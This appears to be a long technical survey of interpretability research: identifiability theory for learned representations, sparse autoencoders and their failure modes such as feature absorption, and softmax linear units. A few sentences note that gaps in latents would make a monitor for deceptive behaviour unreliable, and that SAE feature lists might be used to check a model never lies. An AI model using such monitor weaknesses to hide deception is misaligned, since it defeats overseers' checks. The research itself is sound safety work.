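The T are functions of the factor, such as z and z² for a Gaussian, and the λ are their weights, which depend on u. Q is a fixed base function, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. For Gaussian factors, k is 1 if only the variance changes with u, and 2 if the mean changes too.

The main condition is that u varies enough. With n factors, there must be nk + 1 values of u, from u₀ to uₙₖ, for which the differences λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), …, λ(uₙₖ) − λ(u₀) are linearly independent. Ten factors with changing means and variances (k = 2) would need 21 values. Given this and some technical conditions, any model that matches the distribution of x for every u recovers the functions T up to an invertible linear map. In most cases, further theorems reduce this map to a reordering, so each latent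 is a function of exactly one true factor.

Khemakhem and colleagues give an example with two Gaussian factors whose variances are u and u². Suppose a model has learned a version of them rotated by 45 degrees:

| u | True variances | Correlation between the rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 3 and 9 | −0.50 |

At u = 1 the cloud is round, so the rotation cannot be detected. A stretched cloud at a single value of u would not be enough either, because one could rescale it until it was round and then rotate it. The rotation is ruled out because the same coordinates have to be independent at every u, and the rotated ones are not. If both variances were equal to u, the cloud would be round at every u, and the rotation could not be detected from any number of values. The condition excludes this case because all the difference vectors would be parallel.

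The proof extends the idea to nonlinear mixing. The log-density of x contains a term for how much f stretches space around x. This term doesn't depend on u, so subtracting the log-density at u₀ from the one at u₁ removes it and leaves a linear equation between the true and the learned values of T. With nk of these equations, we can solve for the true values.

One exception that is easy to run into is when the factors are Gaussian and u shifts only their means. Each value of u then gives a cloud of the same shape in a different place. Rotating all the clouds together gives another set that fits the model equally well, so the linear map remains. A side variable has to change the shape of the factors' distributions, not just carry information about the factors.

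### What the side variable achieves in practice

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on artificial data with 40 segments of 1,000 samples, using the segment number as u. They matched each learned latent to a true source and averaged the correlations to get the *mean correlation coefficient*. With five sources, the iVAE scored above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE all failed to recover the sources. The data were generated to meet the theorem's assumptions, so the experiment mainly shows that training can find the solution the theorem guarantees.

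In a second experiment, Khemakhem and colleagues tested time-contrastive learning, an earlier method that trains a classifier to tell which segment a sample came from. In theory, with unlimited data, perfect classification requires learning the sources. They built data in which the average of one coordinate differed strongly between segments. The classifier reached high accuracy from that coordinate alone, without unmixing anything, and the method failed to recover the sources. The iVAE did not have this problem, because it has to fit the whole distribution of the data rather than just tell the segments apart. A method with a valid identifiability theorem can therefore still fail to recover the sources if its training objective has an easier solution on finite data.

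The published version of the iVAE paper also extended the theorem to discrete data. Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in the proof of this extension and withdrew the claim, though their experiments suggest that recovery is also possible with discrete data. Text is discrete, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to language.

It is easy to check whether the observations change with u, but harder to check whether the factors are independent given u, because nobody observes the factors. For a single distribution, independent coordinates always exist, so finding them doesn't show that the factors themselves are independent. With many values of u, one set of coordinates must be independent under all of them, and such a set may not exist, so the data can contradict the assumptions but can't confirm them.

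### Pairs, interventions and sparse dependence

The side variable can also be another observation. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs of pictures in which some factors differ and the rest stay the same, as in two nearby frames of a video. The method doesn't need labels for which factors changed. The pairs help rule out codes like the rotated coordinates in the earlier example, where changing one factor changed both coordinates. A model that must explain a change in one factor by a change in one coordinate can't use that code.

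Their theorem assumes independent continuous factors, a smooth invertible mixing function and a known number of changed factors. The pairs must also vary enough that, for every factor, two possible sets of unchanged factors have only that factor in common. If position and colour always stayed fixed together, the pairs would not distinguish them. Under these conditions, every model that matches the distribution of pairs is disentangled, up to the order of the factors and a separate function applied to each.

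In practice, how many factors change between the two pictures is unknown, so the method estimates it. For each pair, it measures how much the encoder's output for each latent differs between the pictures, sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest difference, and forces the latents below the threshold to agree. Locatello and colleagues trained over 15,000 models on five data sets and reliably obtained disentangled representations without using labels to pick the good runs. This improves markedly on the unsupervised methods, whose results depended heavily on the random seed. They concede that the theorem's assumptions may not hold in practice. Someone who controls a camera or a simulator can ensure that few factors change, but someone using found video would need labels to check.

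In an intervention, an experimenter goes further and changes a factor on purpose. Joshi and colleagues note that recovering both the factors and the causal relations between them typically requires data from several interventions. The experimenter can verify that the interventions took place, but not always that they changed nothing else. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) deals with the harder case in which the interventions are unknown. This case requires an assumption about how the data sets came to differ, which the data alone may not reveal.

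Other theorems restrict the mixing function instead of adding data. Some assume that each factor affects only a few of the observed variables, a condition that *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) tries to relax. This is hard to defend for raw pixels, since a shape that can move anywhere in a picture affects most of them. It is also hard to check, because the true mixing function is hidden. A sparse solution that fits the data shows that a sparse explanation exists, not that it is the right one. (Theorems about sparse dictionaries rest on a different assumption, that few factors are active at once.)

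### Language models: a fixed space without fixed axes

A language model's training data come with a natural side variable, the next token. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, show how much this pins down. A typical language model computes the probability of token y after the context x as

p(y | x) = exp( f(x)·g(y) ) / Σₜ exp( f(x)·g(t) )

where f(x) is the representation in the last layer, g(y) is a learned vector for the token, and the sum runs over all tokens t. Both vectors have M coordinates. For two tokens a and b, the denominators cancel:

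log p(a | x) − log p(b | x) = f(x)·( g(a) − g(b) )

Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities. Then for every context

f(x)·( g(a) − g(b) ) = f′(x)·( g′(a) − g′(b) )

Now choose M pairs of tokens and write the differences between their vectors as the columns of two matrices, L for the first model and L′ for the second. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices are invertible, then

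f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ f′(x)

The matrix in front of f′(x) is the same for every context, so the two representations differ only by a linear map. As in the iVAE proof, the subtraction removes the term that would otherwise prevent a linear relation. Roeder and colleagues call the requirement that the matrices be invertible the *diversity condition*. It needs at least M + 1 tokens whose vectors vary in every direction, which one can check from a model's weights.

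The linear map can't be removed. If we multiply every f(x) by an invertible matrix A and every g(y) by the inverse transpose of A, every product f(x)·g(y) stays the same. For example, with f = (1, 2) and g = (3, 1), the product is 5. Adding the second coordinate of f to the first gives (3, 2), and the matching change turns g into (3, −2), so the product is still 9 − 4 = 5. The first coordinate of f now means something different, though no prediction has changed.

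So if a linear classifier can read a concept off one model, a linear classifier can read it off the other too. The next-token loss does not depend on the choice of axes, so if single neurons in the last layer are meaningful, something else must have made them so, such as the optimiser or a penalty. The loss does not fix the angles between directions either, because A, the linear map between the two models, can stretch the space as well as rotate it.

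Real models never match each other's predictions exactly. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were much closer to linear maps of each other than three earlier layers were. The theorem covers only the last layer, but *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the theory to earlier layers, where representations are nearly fixed up to rigid transformations such as rotations, which would preserve angles but still not axes.

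According to *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), a representation in such a space must keep everything about the past that affects the next-token probabilities if it is to predict the next token as well as possible, but it may drop the rest. The paper also treats a penalty on the covariance of the latents as a "gauge", a choice of coordinates that does not affect the predictions.

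### Concepts from next-token prediction

These results compare models with each other. To connect a model with human concepts, one needs assumptions about where text comes from. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that discrete hidden concepts, such as topic and tense, generate both the context and the next token, and that the two are independent once the concepts are given. The concepts may depend on each other in any way. Under further conditions, the last-layer representation is approximately

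f(x) ≈ A × [log-probability of each joint setting of the concepts, given x] + b

This would explain why linear classifiers so often find concepts in language models. But twenty yes-or-no concepts have about a million joint settings, and a representation with a few thousand coordinates can't keep them all apart. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by writing f(x) as a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of individual concepts. The same twenty concepts then require only 40 numbers.

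The 2026 theorem has three conditions:

- The diversity condition must hold.
- The context must leave almost no uncertainty about the concepts.
- Swapping one token for another must barely change the probabilities of the concepts, and the more certain the context makes them, the smaller the change must be.

The last of these conditions is the most doubtful. Liu and colleagues defend it by arguing that each concept is compatible with many tokens. But a French word or an English word almost determines the language of a text, so the tokens used in the proof can't include one of each. Nobody can test the last two conditions directly without already having the concepts. None of the conditions refers to people, so the theorem would also hold for discrete variables that no human would recognise as concepts.

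Even if all three hold, the concepts still have to be separated from the mixture, and many different sets of concepts would produce the same representation. Liu and colleagues also assume that few concepts are active in any context. They apply this assumption to the probabilities instead of their logarithms, because a log-probability of zero means that a concept is certainly present. They report that their method does better than sparse autoencoders on several families of models, but warn that several sparse solutions may fit equally well and that some may capture noise.

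*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) obtains a stronger form of identifiability for written reasoning. It recovers each discrete concept separately, up to a renaming of its values, one layer of a hierarchy at a time. The result assumes that no two concepts have exactly the same neighbours in the hidden causal graph, and that each layer is fully determined by the one below. It is about what can be determined from the text, and doesn't imply that a network trained on the text has one unit per concept.

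### Testing the grade, and the limits of identifiability

With labelled data, researchers can measure which grade a set of units reaches. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested sparse autoencoders on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain. Simple classifiers recovered every concept almost perfectly from the autoencoders' units, which indicates identifiability up to a linear map. But concepts were spread over several units, and a classifier typically needed about ten for its best performance. Most units responded to only one concept, yet changing the top unit for one concept often affected other concepts in the model's output.

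Mueller and colleagues also tested sparse shift autoencoders, which apply the idea of pairs to language models. They are trained on the differences between the activations for two texts, and a theorem guarantees that they recover the concepts that varied, up to order and scale. They did best or nearly best among the unsupervised methods, as the theory would suggest. Classifiers trained on the labels still did clearly better unless the concepts were very strongly correlated, so classifiers are the better choice when labels are already available.

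Identifiability would not guarantee that a person can understand the result, either. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, treat a model's layers as steps in time and approximate them by one linear map acting on a list of functions of the activations. The eigenvalues of that map don't depend on the choice of coordinates, and they prove that one can estimate the eigenvalues from data with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size. The error shrank at that rate on one of three language models. But the directions associated with the eigenvalues were worse than ordinary principal components at predicting the effect of removing parts of the model's activations on a standard grammatical task, and Dhor and Chen conclude that the identifiable object and the legible object are different.

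Hyvärinen and colleagues similarly caution that even when a network trained with nonlinear ICA recovers a unique and real component, the function that computes it can be too complicated to interpret. They suggest that the main benefit of nonlinear ICA may be something other than interpretability, such as features that transfer to new data sets.

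## Sparse autoencoders: does rewarding sparsity find real features?

If language models store features in superposition, each activation is a sum of a few feature directions out of many thousands. Researchers usually look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate and much simpler network trained on the activations of a finished language model. The language model's weights stay fixed, and the training uses no labels. Researchers hope that the set of directions that explains the activations most sparsely is the one the model actually uses.

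### The architecture and the loss

An SAE has a single hidden layer. Given an activation x, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is a latent, and each latent has its own column of W_dec, its dictionary vector. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a sum of dictionary vectors, each multiplied by how active its latent is, plus a constant. SAEs usually have many more latents than x has coordinates. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, used 73,728 latents for the 2,304 coordinates of one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The standard loss, averaged over many activations, is

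loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. (Some later designs add further scores to this loss.)

The penalty distorts the result even when the dictionary is right. Suppose x consists of one feature with strength 1, and the dictionary contains that feature. The loss for a coefficient z is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2, so the latent always understates the feature's strength. Several newer designs avoid this by controlling the number of active latents more directly. TopK and BatchTopK cap this number, while JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

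### When sparsity identifies the dictionary

Many different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations, so the reconstruction error can't single out the true one. To see how sparsity helps, take two features, A and B, with perpendicular directions of length 1 and a strength of 1 whenever they are on. The rival dictionary is the same pair of directions rotated by 45 degrees. If we allow negative coefficients, both dictionaries rebuild every activation perfectly, but their penalties differ:

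| Features on | Penalty with A and B | Penalty with the rotated pair |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1.41 |
| Both | 2 | 1.41 |

If A and B are independent and equally frequent, the true dictionary has the lower average penalty as long as each feature is on less than about 59% of the time. Methods that relied on independence alone failed because a round Gaussian cloud looks the same however it is rotated. Sparse features don't form a round cloud, so the penalty can differ between the two dictionaries.

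Rewarding sparsity can separate two features only if they sometimes occur separately. If features A and B are always on together, the data contain only their sum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them in that case without further assumptions.

Superposition makes recovery harder, because there are more features than dimensions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works out the best solution for a simplified SAE with no biases or penalty term and the same weights for encoding and decoding. If the feature directions form regular polygons, as in the toy models of superposition, the best solution reads each feature back along its own direction. The earlier example with three directions 120 degrees apart worked this way, and this SAE has the same problem with interference.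 For features with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, it returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. Three directions 120 degrees apart add up to zero, so the strengths (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2, 0) produce the same activation, and no method could tell from that activation which strengths were right. But the simplified SAE doesn't find the sparser of the two answers either.

Cui and colleagues also prove that an SAE fully recovers the features in the limit where each feature's chance of being on approaches zero. Almost every activation then contains at most one feature, so features don't interfere with each other. If the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, this solution is unique up to the order of the latents. Language models are probably far from this limit. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on them had between 80 and 320 latents active at a time.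 Active latents are not the same as active features, but one feature per activation still seems very unlikely. For less sparse cases, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight to errors in the more polysemantic coordinates, which made the latents more monosemantic in their experiments.

Another way to get a guarantee is to change the training algorithm. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, assume that every activation combines a limited number of features with non-negative coefficients, drawn from a dictionary that can have more entries than the activation has dimensions. Their algorithm adjusts each latent's bias during training so that the latent is active rarely but never becomes permanently inactive. It uses no sparsity penalty. They prove that this recovers every feature if the data fit their assumptions and meet some further conditions. On a language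 model with 1.5 billion parameters, an extended version of the algorithm also found more consistent features across runs than TopK did. No one can directly check whether the theorem applies to that language model, because the true features and their coefficients are hidden.

Artificial data allow a direct check because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on data with common and rare features, using the right number of latents and the right average number of active ones, 20. The best design, TopK, recovered only 43% of the features. Reconstruction error depends mostly on the common features, so an SAE can do well on it while missing the rest. Also, 3,200 vectors in a 100-dimensional space offer so many combinations that 20 of them can approximate most activations whether or not they are the true features.

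### Why the penalty can favour the wrong answer

In those artificial data, features were on independently of each other. Real concepts often form hierarchies, in which one concept occurs only together with a more general one. Take A and B again, but suppose that B now occurs only with A. An activation can be A or A + B, but never B alone. One dictionary keeps the two features separate, and the other has one entry for A and one for the merged direction (A + B)/√2:

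| Features on | Penalty with A and B | Penalty with A and the merged direction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild everything perfectly, but the merged one has a lower sparsity penalty and therefore a lower loss. Making the features rarer doesn't change this. Rarity helped the true dictionary in the previous example because each feature then mostly occurred alone, but here B never does. Penalising the number of active latents instead of their total size doesn't help either, since the merged dictionary uses one active latent where the true one uses two.

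Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this effect *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They analyse a family of SAEs in which a number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much of A's direction is added to B's dictionary vector. When both features are on, B's latent supplies that share of A, and A's own latent drops to 1 − δ. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the penalty for the pair falls steadily from 2 to 1 as δ rises. (If the merged vector had to have length 1, the penalty would still fall throughout, but only to 1.41.) At δ = 1, A's latent is active whenever A is on, except when B is on too.

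An experiment with four artificial features confirmed this. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature (the specific one) occurred only with another (the general one), the SAE learned the merged solution. If the general feature's strength varied, absorption was only partial. When both features had strength 1, the general feature's latent was active at 0.22 instead of 1, and it was not active at all when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75. A weaker form of absorption appeared even when the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time.

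Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real language models using spelling, because the right answers are clear. They studied Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. One latent seems to detect words that start with S, but it does not activate on the word "short". A different latent, for variants of "short", activates instead. Its dictionary vector points about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's does, but it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

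Removing the latent for "short" affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than removing any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues first took the "starts with S" part out of that latent's dictionary vector, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the first-letter information had moved into this latent, and the model was using it there.

They found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. They consider their measure conservative because it counts only cases where the main latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent clearly activates in its place. A related effect, *feature splitting*, is less worrying. For example, one SAE had separate latents for words with a lower-case L and words with an upper-case L, which are easy to spot and combine.

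Absorption is hard to spot because people usually interpret a latent by reading passages on which it is active. For the S latent, those passages all contain words that start with S, so the description "starts with S" fits them perfectly. The gaps show up only if someone also checks whether the latent is inactive on other words that start with S. Such gaps are harmless in a spelling latent, but they would make a latent for deceptive behaviour a poor basis for a monitor.

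### Automated interpretability scores

Because each SAE has tens of thousands of latents, researchers mostly rely on a judge's rating. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes a description of each latent from up to 15 passages. A second copy then uses the description to predict which of 100 other passages activate the latent. Half of them do, and the score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing would give 0.5.

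Absorption hardly affects the score this procedure produces, because the 50 inactive passages are a random sample and rarely include the few words on which a latent has a gap. The score also depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. It doesn't test the dictionary vector, which determines how changing the latent affects the model.

A description can also score well without distinguishing its latent from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents that human experts had labelled and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 latents, and 82% of the latents shared their label with at least one other. Identifying one latent out of 722 takes about 9.5 bits of information. A label provided 6.65 bits on average, leaving 2.85 bits, which is equivalent to a choice among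 about seven latents.

Much of this overlap is harmless. The latents came from two language models and many layers, and it would be odd if only one layer tracked plural nouns. But ten latents with the label "she" all came from the same layer and component. Each could get a high score for that label, even though the label doesn't distinguish it from the other nine. McCann suggests a stricter test, where the judge has to tell passages that activate a latent from passages that activate a similar one instead. If both latents fit the description equally well, the judge would be right only about half the time.

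### Random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three versions whose dictionary vectors or encoder were random or nearly so. Besides the judge's score, they used two other common tests. *Sparse probing* picks the single latent that best predicts a label, such as the sentiment or language of a text, and measures the accuracy. *Causal editing* swaps some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. These are the results for a BatchTopK SAE on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

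| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary vectors stay near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random dictionary vectors | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The nearly equal scores mentioned earlier come from taking the best baseline for each test, but no single baseline came close to the trained SAE on every test. The near-random dictionary came closest on the judge's score and causal editing but did worse on sparse probing. The fully random dictionary nearly matched the trained SAE on sparse probing but did much worse on causal editing. With a random encoder, the judge scored only about 30% of latents above 0.7. Across several designs, layers and models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal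 editing.

Each vector in the near-random dictionary had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting vector being close enough to reach a given feature's direction is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. They conclude that the SAE must be scoring well without learning meaningful directions.

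That conclusion seems too strong. A vector can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so reaching 0.6 would take a lot of learning. Tightening the limit to 0.95 gives better evidence, because it leaves room for a similarity of only about 0.31 with a feature. The causal editing score then fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and sparse probing from 0.66 to 0.64. These tests are evidently not very sensitive to how well the dictionary vectors line up with features.

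Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced each weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance, in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The judge's scores for the randomised models came close to those for trained models mainly at the larger sizes.

In a control experiment, each token got a fresh random vector every time it occurred, and the scores dropped to near chance. The scores therefore reflected real structure, but it probably comes from the text. Most words and topics are rare, so language is already sparse, and a random network may pass this sparsity on. Heap and colleagues show with toy models that random networks could preserve or even increase it, but they leave open which explanation holds for language models. Chess may be different, since a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be sparse in the record of a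 game. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

### Different seeds

If the loss had one clear best solution and training reliably found it, two SAEs with different random seeds would learn the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose tested this by pairing the latents of two SAEs to maximize average similarity. They counted a pair as shared only if matching on the encoder vectors and matching on the dictionary vectors both produced it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on the small model Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, shared 42% of their latents.

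Training more SAEs produced matches for some of the remaining latents, but with nine seeds, about 35% of an average SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap between SAEs, while larger dictionaries and having more latents active at once reduced it.

Latents that appeared in several runs tended to get higher interpretability scores, but many that didn't were interpretable too. One run had a latent, scored at 0.87, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in another run responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. So a single run misses features that a person would find meaningful.

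SAEs with the older L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, which counts in their favour but doesn't make their dictionaries correct. When features form a hierarchy, the L1 penalty rewards the merged solution in every run, so different runs could learn the same wrong features. TopK recovered by far the most true features in the artificial test, though Korznikov and colleagues did not include the L1 design there. They also found that TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its random baselines again came close.

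### From detecting a concept to changing it

People often want to control a model by changing a latent, for example increasing a "positive sentiment" latent to make the output more cheerful. Mueller and colleagues found with their four known concepts that changing a latent often affects other concepts too, even if the latent responds to only one.

Mueller and colleagues measured side effects by dividing a latent's effect on its own concept by its total effect on the other three. On Gemma-2-2B, when the concepts were nearly uncorrelated in the training data, this ratio averaged 0.25 for the standard design and 0.45 for TopK, so the combined side effects were typically larger than the intended effect. A few latents did much better than average, which shows that some concepts can be controlled cleanly. The researchers increased each latent to five times its normal maximum, and smaller increases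 might have caused smaller side effects relative to the intended effect.

The side effects arose because each latent moved several concepts by itself, not because latents interfered with each other. Changing two latents at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects.

Interpretability scores also don't reliably predict which SAEs are good for steering a model's output. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and ranked them both by the judge's score and by how well their latents steered the output. The rank correlation was 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE of a pair also steered better about 65% of the time, against 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest for the sparsest SAEs and disappeared for those with 500 or more active latents.

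Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence about the next token when amplified. This improved steering by about half compared with the best earlier selection method. Among the selected latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering performance was roughly zero. The judge's score is based on the passages that activate a latent, while steering depends on the latent's effect on the output. A loss that combines reconstruction error and sparsity doesn't directly reward that effect.

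### Better measures and partial dictionaries

Defenders of SAEs can fairly reply that many of these results show weaknesses in the scores. Korznikov and colleagues themselves describe their paper as a critique of evaluation methods and not a verdict on SAEs. They propose that anyone with a new design also train the same random baselines, since clearly beating those baselines would be better evidence of real features than a high score alone.

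One better measure already exists. Heap and colleagues put a number on how closely a latent is tied to single tokens, by calculating the entropy of its activation over different tokens. A latent that is active only on "Paris" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. High entropy alone is not a good sign, because a latent that responds to noise has it too. Together with the judge's score, though, it distinguishes all three cases:

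| Language model | Judge's score | Entropy over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises in later layers |
| Randomised weights | Often similarly high | Mostly low |
| Fresh random vector for each token | Near chance | High throughout |

So SAEs on trained models find predictable latents that aren't tied to one or two words, which SAEs on random models lack. These latents may not be the features the model uses.

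A dictionary can also be useful without being complete or unique. Paulo and Belrose suggest viewing an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", one of several ways to divide it up. An ordinary classifier is still the better choice for concepts that already have labels, but SAEs are more useful for suggesting concepts that nobody thought to label. An SAE can miss some of these concepts and still help, and a researcher can test each suggestion by intervening on the model, as with the Arabic-script feature.

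Some hoped-for uses of SAEs require much more. Paulo and Belrose mention listing all of a model's features to check, for instance, that it will never lie. The list would need to have no important omissions, and each latent would need to be active whenever its concept is present. Current SAEs miss interpretable features that other runs find, and because of absorption, the latents they do have can fail to activate when their concepts are present.

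## Softmax linear units: an activation function meant to give each neuron one meaning

Sparse autoencoders look for features in a trained model. Before turning to them, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried changing the model itself so that its neurons would be readable. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) replaced the language model's activation function. This made more of the neurons easy to interpret, with almost no loss in performance, but it also seems to have hidden other features.

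### How SoLU works

Language models are usually transformers, which alternate between attention layers and feedforward layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and feedforward layers process each position separately. A neuron in a feedforward layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result x through an activation function. A common choice is GeLU, which is approximately

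GeLU(x) ≈ x · sigmoid(1.7x)

The sigmoid acts as a smooth switch between 0 and 1, and each neuron has its own. The *softmax linear unit*, or SoLU, uses a softmax instead, which depends on all the neurons in the layer:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The softmax factors always add up to 1, so a larger factor for one neuron means smaller factors for the others. In a layer with four neurons, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), because the large values suppress the small ones. A feature that uses only one neuron keeps most of its size, as (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A feature spread evenly over all four, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This discourages superposition, so training should favour giving important features their own neurons.

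SoLU models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the drop was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU. This standard component subtracts the mean of a layer's values, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. With it, SoLU models of up to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters) performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size.

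### What LayerNorm restores

LayerNorm ignores the overall size of its input. If every value is ten times smaller, the output is the same, so LayerNorm can undo SoLU's suppression. This table shows a feature that uses one neuron, a feature of the same length that uses all four, and the two together (leaving out the learned scale and shift):

| Features on | Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
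| One-neuron feature | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (1.42, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| Spread-out feature | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Both | (3, −1, 1, −1) | (2.56, −0.02, 0.12, −0.02) | (1.73, −0.62, −0.50, −0.62) |

Researchers interpret the values after SoLU, where the spread-out feature looks weak. But the rest of the model receives the values after LayerNorm, which restores the feature to full strength. When the one-neuron feature is also on, the spread-out one barely changes the output. This fits Elhage and colleagues' hypothesis that features with their own neurons dominate whenever they are present, and that other features have a large effect only when those are absent.

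The recovery isn't always this exact. Most spread-out patterns come back somewhat distorted, and (1, 1, 1, 1) disappears entirely because LayerNorm subtracts the mean. But the softmax denominator always cancels, since it is the same for every neuron in the layer:

LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x · exp(x))

So the denominator has no effect on what the model computes. It changes only the numbers that researchers look at.

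Elhage and colleagues added the LayerNorm to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier. They later came to believe that it improved performance at least partly by allowing superposition again, and they count this as circumstantial evidence for the superposition hypothesis. The evidence is weak, because better scaling could also explain the improvement.

### The blinded study

Three of the researchers judged whether 660 neurons were interpretable, without knowing which model each came from. For each of five model sizes, they looked at 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one. The other 60 came from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU. A judge spent one to two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 text snippets that strongly activated it. The judge counted the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest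 activations.

In models with 1 to 40 layers, the judges found about 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable, a difference much too large to be due to chance. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 33% and 42%, or about 20 neurons against 25, which could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the gain shrank. Larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise, or SoLU may simply help less in deep models. The 16-layer model with only the LayerNorm scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models of the same depth, so SoLU itself may account for only part of the gain.

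The training loss didn't include any rating of interpretability, so in that sense the study was an independent check. However, the judges looked only at strong activations, and only before the LayerNorm, where SoLU makes neurons look cleaner. One judge found a bigger difference than the others, about 20% against 60%, apparently because they were less willing to ignore small activations. SoLU shrinks small activations before the LayerNorm, which may partly explain the bigger difference.

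SoLU did help the researchers understand some neurons. In a one-layer model, they could read a neuron's effect on the output directly from the weights. One neuron fired on base64 text, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Consistent with that apparent meaning, it made random-looking strings of mixed-case letters more likely and common English words less likely. In larger models, they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and one for numbers that count people. They had previously made almost no progress on the first feedforward layer, but with SoLU many of its neurons were easy to understand.

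### What weak activations reveal

The researchers also compared neurons before and after the LayerNorm, this time including weak activations. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after the LayerNorm than before it, which is what one would expect if the model passes other features through as weak activations. The check was informal, not blinded, and covered only one neuron, though the researchers had the same impression of other neurons that seemed interpretable.

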